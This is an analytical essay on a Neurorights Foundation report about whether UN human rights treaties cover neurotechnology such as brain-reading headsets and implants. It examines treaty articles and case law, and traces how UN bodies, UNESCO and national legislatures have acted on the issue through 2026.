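Article 9 guarantees liberty and security of person. In General Comment No. 35 (2014), the Human Rights Committee wrote that liberty concerns confinement of the body, and that security means "freedom from injury to the body and the mind", or bodily and mental integrity. Genser and colleagues object that this would not cover a person "trapped within one's own body" by a device that controls their behaviour. But the Committee also wrote that further restraints on someone already in detention, such as physical restraining devices, can deprive them of liberty. A device that took control of a prisoner's limbs would have much the same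 effect as shackles. It would also be hard to deny that taking over someone's decisions injures their mind.

The headset, by contrast, neither confines nor injures its wearer. Genser and colleagues are therefore right that Article 9 offers little protection against it beyond limiting how long police may hold a suspect while analysts decode a scan.

Genser and colleagues' worry about Article 8, on slavery and forced labour, is weaker. The article lets courts impose hard labour as a punishment, and they fear that a court could sentence someone to work while wearing a device that alters brain activity. But the exception permits only the labour, so Article 7 would still apply to anything the prison did to the prisoner's brain.

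### Three proposed repairs

Genser and colleagues want the Committee against Torture to state that monitoring and interpreting people's brain activity against their wishes, or without their knowledge, is cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. This would cover a detainee monitored while asleep, but it is too broad as a general rule because it would also cover an emergency EEG on an unconscious patient.

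A rule that depends on consent is also too weak in detention, where it matters most. Police could ask a suspect to agree to wear a brain-recording headset, and a frightened suspect might sign. Andrew warns that the imbalance of power in detention may compromise voluntary decisions. The Human Rights Committee's General Comment No. 20 raises a similar concern about experiments, listing detainees among the people who need special protection because they may be unable to give valid consent. A ban on using brain recordings to find out what detainees think would therefore have to apply even to those who consented.

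The report's second proposal is that the Human Rights Committee "redefine mental integrity" in its general comment on Article 9. The report does not define it, although whether the headset violates this right depends on the definition. Andorno (2025) compares two definitions in *Analysis of the existing European human rights framework*, a study for the Council of Europe. The philosopher Andrea Lavazza proposed a broad one, under which nobody may read, spread or alter a person's mental states or neural data without consent. Andorno considers this so broad that it duplicates mental privacy and self-determination. He prefers to define mental integrity by harm, as the mind's equivalent of the right to physical integrity.

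Under Andorno's definition, a headset that stimulates the brain and causes distress violates mental integrity, while one that silently records thoughts violates privacy. This division is tidy and fits the Human Rights Committee's emphasis on injury. But states may limit the right to privacy, so a detainee whose thoughts were recorded would have to rely on freedom of thought, or on the ban on degrading treatment, for protection without exceptions.

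The American Convention on Human Rights and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights already protect mental integrity by name. So does Article 17 of the disability convention, which guarantees it to people with disabilities "on an equal basis with others". That phrase implies that other people have the right too.

The European Court has referred to mental integrity in several cases, including one about a disabled man whom the police failed to protect from harassment and one about a detainee who endured assault, insults and sleep deprivation. Andorno considers these cases not entirely comparable to neurotechnology because the harm in them was somehow an indirect result of other people's behaviour, whereas a hacked implant would harm the brain directly. It is not clear why this difference should matter to a court. Direct harm is usually easier to attribute to someone than indirect harm, and sleep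 deprivation is itself a fairly direct harm.

Andorno nonetheless finds the scope of mental integrity vague and calls existing frameworks "ill-prepared", which is close to the foundation's verdict. His main reason is that courts may take years to settle these questions and usually rule only on individual cases. He recommends that the Council of Europe first adopt a non-binding instrument. (He also helped to start this debate, as Ienca's co-author on the 2017 proposal for four new rights.)

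Istace (2025), in *Establishing Neurorights*, draws a different conclusion from the same vagueness. He argues that anyone who proposes a new right must show that existing law is inadequate, and that nobody has yet done so. Freedom of thought, privacy and integrity are underdeveloped, but he thinks committees and courts can derive the necessary protection from them. Derived protection would also have a clearer place in the law, since a rule derived from the right to privacy would have the same limits as that right. He concedes that deriving rights always involves some invention. He also concedes that a new right written only for neurotechnology would be easier to define, because it could list specific abuses instead of covering every wrongful interference with a mind.

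Istace raises a practical problem for the foundation's plan. General comments usually interpret one right each, while neurotechnology affects several. In the confession example, the recording could count as degrading treatment under one comment, which is always unlawful, and as an interference with privacy under another, which a court could authorise. The committees would need to decide which rule prevails.

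Article 15 of the torture convention forbids courts to use a statement made as a result of torture. Genser and colleagues' third proposal is that the Committee against Torture extend this ban to brain data obtained without free consent, and apply it in civil cases, military commissions and immigration hearings as well as criminal trials. They rely on a Special Rapporteur's 2014 view that "statement" includes physical evidence.

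Genser and colleagues' proposals do not quite fit together. Article 15 mentions only torture, so if the Committee classed the headset as ill-treatment rather than torture, a court could still admit the confession under the article's literal wording. The committees have already addressed much of this gap. In General Comment No. 2 (2008), the Committee against Torture wrote that Articles 3 to 15 apply to ill-treatment as well as torture. In General Comment No. 32 (2007), the Human Rights Committee wrote that courts may not use confessions or, in principle, "other evidence" obtained in breach of Article 7. Genser and colleagues cite both passages, but for other points.

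Once a committee accepts that using the headset is ill-treatment, the evidence should be excluded. Proving that police used it would be harder. Genser and colleagues note that a lack of evidence may put complainants at a disadvantage. Andrew suggests that EEG and fMRI might one day document the psychological trauma of abuse, but that would not help someone the recording did not harm. A legal duty to log every recording would be more useful.

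### Why identity ranks last

Genser and colleagues rank identity last because the terms that might protect it have no clear meaning. Their first example is the undefined word "conscience" in Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

The Human Rights Committee has partly clarified what "conscience" means. General Comment No. 22 derives a right to refuse military service from Article 18 because killing may seriously conflict with a person's conscience. This treats conscience as moral conviction, which is narrower than a sense of self. A device that changed someone's moral convictions would clearly interfere with conscience in this sense, but one that made them more sociable or less anxious might not.

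Their other example is Article 8 of the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which protects a child's identity, "including nationality, name and family relations". Argentina proposed the article after its military government had taken the children of people it made disappear and given them to other families. The word "including" leaves room for other elements of identity, and Genser and colleagues suggest that the Committee on the Rights of the Child add mental faculties.

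That would be an awkward fit. The article requires states to help re-establish a child's identity when it has been illegally taken away. A court can restore a name or a family tie, but it can hardly restore a personality. Children's personalities also change as they grow up, and schools and parents try to influence them. Article 19, which protects children from "mental violence" and injury, is a better basis, and Genser and colleagues discuss it too.

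The report overlooks the covenant's right to privacy. In *Coeriel and Aurik v. Netherlands* (1994), a case about two men who wanted to change their surnames, the Human Rights Committee described privacy as the sphere in which a person can freely express their identity. The European Court has taken a similar approach in rulings, listed by Andorno, on names, ethnicity, sexual identity and access to information about one's origins. A committee could build on these cases, but it would have to extend them, because they concern how a person appears in records and in society, not whether the person still feels like themselves.

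Andorno cites the foundation's ranking of identity with apparent approval. Istace is more critical and finds the foundation's proposed right "overly vague". He asks what a sense of self is and which acts would unduly disrupt it. He would rather develop freedom of thought as a right not to have one's thoughts unduly altered. Such a right is easier to apply, since a court can ask what someone did to a person's thinking without first deciding who that person really is. It may miss some cases, such as a device that changes a prisoner's temperament but not their opinions.

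### The patient and the mice

The report's human evidence that devices can disrupt identity comes from one man, who had used an implanted electrode for seven years to treat his depression. According to Genser and colleagues, he said that he had begun to interact with others differently and that this disrupted his sense of who he was. In their chapter on women's rights, they add that he considered his new way of interacting "inappropriate".

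The 2017 *Nature* article they cite for this is more cautious, although Yuste was an author of both. In it, the man told a focus group that he had begun to wonder about his behaviour, such as a remark he later thought was inappropriate. He could not tell whether it came from the device, his depression or something deeper in himself, so he did not attribute a change to the electrode.

His story should still be taken seriously, because a treatment harms patients if it leaves them unsure which actions are their own. The story is a reason to improve warnings and follow-up care, but it doesn't show how often this happens. It also isn't evidence about coercion, since he was receiving treatment for an illness.

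Genser and colleagues base their fears about control on two mouse studies from 2019, one of them from Yuste's own laboratory. They write that scientists "could force the mice to behave in a predetermined way". In both studies, researchers trained mice to lick for water when they saw a certain visual pattern, then used light to activate neurons that respond to the pattern. The mice licked as if they had seen it.

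These experiments are impressive evidence that artificial stimulation can stand in for something an animal sees. They do not show that it can override a decision, because the mice were doing what they had learned to do for a reward. The method also required surgery and genetic changes that made the neurons sensitive to light. Genser and colleagues acknowledge that people will not have this technology for many years. It will probably involve an implant, the kind of device they think the torture convention already covers.

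### Self-determination belongs to peoples

Genser and colleagues find that only Articles 1 and 2 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights already protect neurorights, and only when read together. They describe Article 1 as protecting "the right of individuals to self-determination" and conclude that technologies that disrupt the sense of self or interfere with free decisions clearly violate it.

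Article 1 gives the right of self-determination to "all peoples", not to individuals, and concerns matters such as a people's political status and natural resources. In *Lubicon Lake Band v. Canada* (1990), Bernard Ominayak, the chief of a Cree community in Alberta, complained to the Human Rights Committee that Canada had violated his people's self-determination by allowing oil and gas exploration on their land. The Committee replied that an individual cannot claim to be the victim of a violation of Article 1, because it confers rights on peoples. It considered the case under Article 27, on the rights of minorities, and found a violation. In later cases the Committee has used Article 1 to help interpret other rights, but it has not interpreted the article as giving individuals a right to free will.

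This is a serious error by the foundation's own standard. Genser and colleagues value the UN treaties partly because individuals can complain to the treaty bodies, but nobody could bring a complaint about a brain implant under Article 1. Article 2 cannot support one either, because it only forbids discrimination in the covenant's other rights.

Without Article 1, the covenant has no article left in the group of those that already protect people. This mostly shows that Genser and colleagues put the wrong article in that group, not that the treaties are ill-equipped, as the foundation argues. Article 7 belongs there instead because it protects individuals, allows no exceptions and, as the Committee has read it since 1992, covers mental integrity. A prisoner whose guards stimulated his brain by force could rely on it today.

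## What the report asked of the UN and what has happened since

A prisoner who relied on Article 7 would still have to persuade the Human Rights Committee that the article covers neurotechnology. Genser and colleagues made six recommendations to the UN, mostly meant to settle questions like this in advance.

The report recommends that the Secretary-General lead a system-wide approach, perhaps through a high-level panel that includes industry. Treaty bodies would adopt or amend general comments. The General Assembly might pass a resolution or declaration, which would not bind states. Special Rapporteurs would report on the subject, and the Human Rights Council could adopt a resolution and consider appointing a rapporteur for neurotechnology alone. UN officials would work out how the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights apply to neurotechnology companies, and might write a code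 of conduct. The UN would also educate the public. A new treaty would be considered later, and only if these measures left enough gaps to warrant one.

Combining these measures is sensible because each does something the others cannot. Treaties bind states, and some let individuals file complaints, but they do not bind companies, which hold much of the data. National laws can bind companies, but each country defines the problem differently, and Genser and colleagues think the UN could supply common definitions. However, they addressed the guidance for companies to a Special Representative on business, a post that the Human Rights Council had replaced with a working group in 2011.

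### The weight of a general comment

General comments are the plan's main remedy. Genser and colleagues write in a footnote that these comments are "binding on all state parties", but most international lawyers would disagree. None of the seven treaties gives its committee the power to issue binding interpretations. For example, Article 40 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets the Human Rights Committee send states "such general comments as it may consider appropriate" but gives them no legal force.

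The International Law Commission, the UN body that helps to codify international law, addressed the question in 2018. It concluded that the relevance of a committee's pronouncement depends on the rules of the treaty concerned. A pronouncement may prompt states to agree on an interpretation, or to act in a way that reveals one, and that agreement or conduct counts when a court interprets the treaty. But the Commission added that nobody should presume a state has accepted an interpretation because it stayed silent. A committee's general comment on brain data would therefore not become binding just because no government objected.

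In 1995, responding to a general comment on reservations to the covenant, the United States denied that the Human Rights Committee could issue binding interpretations. The United Kingdom also wrote that general comments are not legally binding but command great respect.

The International Court of Justice takes a similar view. In *Diallo* (2010), it gave "great weight" to the Human Rights Committee's interpretation of the covenant but noted that it had no duty to follow that interpretation. In *Qatar v. United Arab Emirates* (2021), it disagreed with the race committee's 2004 general recommendation on non-citizens and held that the race convention's term "national origin" does not include current nationality. A general comment is therefore an unreliable way to close a gap that comes from a treaty's wording.

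A general comment would still be useful where the covenant's wording is broad, as with "degrading treatment". The Committee would apply it when questioning governments and deciding complaints, and lawyers could cite it in national courts. But it would help people in some countries much more than in others. The United States has ratified the covenant but does not let individuals complain to the Committee, so an American whose headset data was misused could not take the case there.

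Two months before the report, the UN human rights office had proposed a more cautious approach. In a background paper that Genser and colleagues quote, it wrote that the first question was whether existing law already provides "a sufficient basis" for dealing with neurotechnology. It thought there "may be some interpretation and implementation gaps". A general comment can fix a gap in interpretation, but a gap in implementation means states are not carrying out a rule they already have. Genser and colleagues also cite the paper as leaving open a new treaty. In the sentence they quote, the office does not mention a treaty and instead suggests that case law, soft law and domestic laws "could go far" towards better protection.

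### The Human Rights Council and its experts

By December 2026 the UN had acted on most of the recommendations in some form, but not on the main one.

| What the report asked for | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| System-wide approach, perhaps with a high-level panel | Separate projects in several UN bodies; no sign of a panel |
| General comments on neurotechnology | Two invitations from the Human Rights Council; no sign of a comment |
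| General Assembly resolution or declaration | No sign of one on neurotechnology alone; UNESCO recommendation adopted in 2025 |
| Rapporteurs' reports, a Council resolution, perhaps a new rapporteur | Two resolutions and two reports on privacy; no sign of a new rapporteur |
| UN guidance for companies | Guidance from academics; no sign of a UN code of conduct |
| Public education | Some UN news coverage; no sign of a wider campaign |

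The Human Rights Council acted first, adopting resolution 51/3 in October 2022, five months after the report. In the resolution, the Council asked its Advisory Committee, a group of independent experts, to study how neurotechnology affects human rights, and invited the treaty bodies to consider the subject.

The UN Human Rights Council Advisory Committee's *Impact, opportunities and challenges of neurotechnology* (2024) concluded that human rights provide an "adequate and flexible principle-based framework", but that the UN needs to clarify the standards and states need to enforce them. It described the arguments for and against new rights and credited the neurorights proposal with showing why clarification was urgent. It suggested adapting existing rights around four ideas, essentially the four rights Ienca and Andorno proposed in 2017 rather than the foundation's five.

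The experts gave particularly little support to the foundation's proposed right to fair access to mental augmentation. They urged caution about devices that enhance healthy people, because nobody yet understands the devices' long-term effects. They accepted that there is a duty to provide safe devices without discrimination, but wrote that people who need them should come first.

The experts also interpreted existing law more broadly than Genser and colleagues had. They wrote that subjecting detainees to brain-reading techniques is "clearly a form of prohibited pressure", relying on the Human Rights Committee's 2007 general comment on fair trials. Their interpretation covers the foundation's confession example even if the detainee does not suffer. It is not binding, and a court might disagree, but it shows that lawyers can reach the result the foundation wants under existing law.

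The experts asked the UN treaty bodies to draft new general comments. Their priorities were Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, on freedom of thought, and Article 17 of the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, on physical and mental integrity. The experts also wanted states to consider international instruments that would suspend or ban dangerous uses of neurotechnology, including by police and the military.

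The Council's response was narrower. In resolution 58/6, adopted without a vote on 2 April 2025, it asked the Advisory Committee to draft guidelines for "applying the existing human rights framework" to neurotechnology. The experts had offered to deliver principles by the 60th session, but the Council set the deadline at the 64th. The 62nd session ended in July 2026 (Velez, 2026, *Human Rights Council concludes its 62nd session with action on country crises*), so the guidelines should arrive in early 2027.

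The wording suggests that states have little interest in creating new rights. GESDA, a Geneva foundation that studies emerging science, reported in March 2026 that the early debates there were about how to apply established principles. It expected governments to coordinate through dialogue and standards rather than a single treaty. This is a practical objection to a neurorights treaty, the Neurorights Foundation's last resort, because governments would have to be willing to negotiate one even if the legal case for it were good.

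A dedicated rapporteur also looks unlikely for now. People the Advisory Committee consulted worried about scarce resources and feared that a new technology mandate would overlap with existing ones and produce contradictory standards. The experts recommended further discussion, but the Council did not mention the idea in its 2025 resolution.

### The missing general comments

The Council repeated its invitation to the treaty bodies in 2025, but there is no sign that any of them has adopted a general comment on neurotechnology. The Neurorights Foundation lists briefings for the committees on racial discrimination and torture on *Advocacy*, its page about its work at the UN. It does not list a general comment, though it would have every reason to publicize one if one existed.

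The closest precedent is still the 2021 comment on children's rights in the digital environment, which predates the report and includes a passage on neuromarketing. It shows that a committee can address neurotechnology in a few lines of a broader text. The foundation might get results sooner by asking for such passages than by asking each committee for a separate comment.

### A rapporteur closer to the foundation

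The Special Rapporteur on privacy has been more receptive to neurorights than the Advisory Committee. In *Foundations and principles for the regulation of neurotechnologies*, Brian Nougrères (2025) proposed principles for a model law that countries could adapt. She defined neurorights as a category of human rights and listed five aims that closely match the foundation's list, including a right to one's "natural cerebral identity". She did not explain whether neurorights add anything to the rights people already have.

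Her principles, like the foundation's, require prior consent for collecting neural data and contain no exception for medical emergencies. A country that adopted them would need to add one.

Brian Nougrères had also proposed updating the General Assembly's 1990 guidelines on computerised personal data. Under her version, organisations could process neural data only for health purposes or certain kinds of scientific research. Her proposal would give the foundation something like the General Assembly standard it wanted, but it would go much further than requiring consent. A company could not sell a headset that used brain signals to control a video game, even to an adult who understood the risks.

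In October 2025 she followed this with a second report and a call to action. JURIST's *Lack of international model law for neurotechnology and neurodata raises privacy concerns* (2025) noted that most countries still had no legislation on neurorights.

### Police, courts and consent

The UN's most specific proposals concern criminal justice. In December 2024 the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to report on neurotechnology and other emerging technologies in justice systems. Inside BCI's *UN Secretary-General recommends banning coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems* (2026) describes the resulting report, dated 27 August 2026. In it, Secretary-General António Guterres recommends that states ban any compulsory or coercive use of neurotechnology in the administration of justice. The ban would cover lie detection, attempts to decode thoughts or memories, and devices that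 alter brain activity.

Guterres also wants courts to exclude neural data that officials obtain through torture or ill-treatment, or by violating freedom of thought and opinion. The exclusion would apply in "any proceedings", which would include the civil and immigration cases that worried Genser and colleagues. It would also cover data from a painless interrogation, because a detainee could invoke freedom of thought.

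He would still allow uses to which a person gives free, informed and revocable consent, provided they have access to an independent lawyer of their choosing. Courts would have to examine any claim of consent with particular care because detention is coercive. These safeguards are stronger than a signed form alone, but weaker than a complete ban on decoding detainees' thoughts.

Since the 2000s, Indian police have used an EEG test that supposedly detects whether a suspect experienced the events of a crime, according to Inside BCI. In 2010, India's Supreme Court ruled that forcing someone to take a related brain-wave test breaches the constitutional protection against self-incrimination. The court relied on an existing right, twelve years before the foundation's report. Police may still test people who consent before a magistrate, and some suspects ask for the test in the hope of clearing their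 names.

Guterres's recommendations do not bind states and have no timetable. According to Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you* (2026), Claudia Fuentes Julio, a senior UN human rights official, presented them to a General Assembly committee on 15 October. The report also warns that governments could obtain data from consumer headsets and use it in court. A ban on police headsets would not prevent this, so Guterres separately asks states to limit how anyone collects, sells, keeps and reuses neural data.

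### UNESCO and the companies

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, has produced the broadest soft law so far. Its member states took the final step towards adopting a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology on 5 November 2025, and it took effect a week later, as Infomediu's *Ethics of neurotechnology* (2025) reported. The recommendation advises against non-therapeutic use on children and warns against using neurotechnology to monitor workers' productivity. Both points apply directly to the classroom and factory in the foundation's Chinese examples. China is a UNESCO member, so the recommendation covers it even though the civil and political covenant does not bind it. However, no state has a legal duty to follow the recommendation.

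Academics have done more than the UN to write guidance for companies. In January 2026 Timo Istace, who had argued against rushing to create new rights, and Sjors Ligthart of Tilburg University published principles on neurotechnology for states and businesses. Geneva Academy's *Anticipating human rights risks in neurotechnology* explains that the business principles apply the UN Guiding Principles and build on the Advisory Committee's study. Under these principles, companies should identify the risks of their products and prevent or reduce them. The principles are voluntary, and a company that profits from selling brain data has little reason to adopt them unless a regulator or customer insists.

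The UN does not yet have the unified approach that the foundation wanted. Genser and colleagues complained in 2022 about the growing number of "competing and differing" soft-law standards, and the UN has since added several more. The foundation says the UN Office on Drugs and Crime is also developing guidance for law enforcement. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, which advises the Secretary-General, has written that the UN needs to provide a normative framework and has suggested a forum for regulators, companies and users. Such a forum would do much of what the foundation wanted from a high-level panel.

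Public education has been patchy. In November 2025, UN News (2025) said that manufacturers of headbands, watches and ear pods could sell the data these devices collect "without restriction". This claim was wrong for the European Union, whose data protection law covers such data, and for several US states.

### Whose influence?

Most of these developments came after the report, but the report did not necessarily cause them. UNESCO began its work in 2019, the Secretary-General named neurotechnology as a human rights issue in September 2021, and the human rights office wrote its background paper in March 2022.

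The Neurorights Foundation says it supported the drafting of the Council's first resolution, assisted the Advisory Committee with its study, and improved UNESCO's draft. It also attributes the Secretary-General's interest to a meeting with him. The foundation is describing its own lobbying, but its claims are plausible because it had access to senior officials and few other groups were campaigning on the issue. The page where it makes these claims does not mention the 2022 report.

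UN documents give the report little direct credit either. In the main text of its study, the UN Human Rights Council Advisory Committee cites the 2017 *Nature* article, a market analysis by the foundation and the foundation's review of 30 companies, but not the report. Brian Nougrères cites Yuste repeatedly, but not the report. Outside the UN, Andorno cited the report's ranking of the neurorights. The foundation probably helped to put neurotechnology on the UN's agenda, but there is little evidence that its analysis of the treaties influenced the UN's later decisions.

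### National laws did not wait

Genser and colleagues predicted that further interpretation of the treaties "will drive the creation of new national laws". So far, countries have legislated without that interpretation. Chile amended its constitution in October 2021, seven months before the report. Spain adopted a non-binding charter of digital rights in July 2021. The Advisory Committee also lists a French bioethics law that prohibits activities that modify the brain and pose a serious danger to health.

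Genser and colleagues write that Chile's and Spain's actions prompted a committee of the Organization of American States to issue its own declaration on neurotechnology. The declaration came out in August 2021, two months before Chile's amendment, but Chilean lawmakers had been debating the change since 2020, so their proposal could have had that effect.

The US states of Colorado and California also passed laws on neural data in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut did so in 2025. Each state added neural data to an existing privacy law, so none needed a treaty body to interpret anything. The foundation campaigned for the Colorado law and sponsored the California bill. Its lobbying of state legislators has produced enforceable rules faster than its proposals to the treaty bodies have.

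The UN could still contribute an agreed international definition of neural data, through a general comment, a model law or UNESCO. This would help legislators avoid the differences now found among the state laws. Connecticut covers only the central nervous system, while California also covers peripheral nerves, such as those in the wrist. Colorado protects neural data only if someone uses it, or intends to use it, to identify a person. A company that used brain signals to estimate its customers' moods, but not to identify them, might fall outside that rule.

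The prediction that a UN committee's interpretation would drive new laws is still untested, because no committee has issued one. But legislators have passed laws without waiting for one, and companies have more reason to fear a national regulator than a general comment. In his successful 2023 case against Emotiv, Girardi relied on the constitutional amendment he had promoted as a senator.
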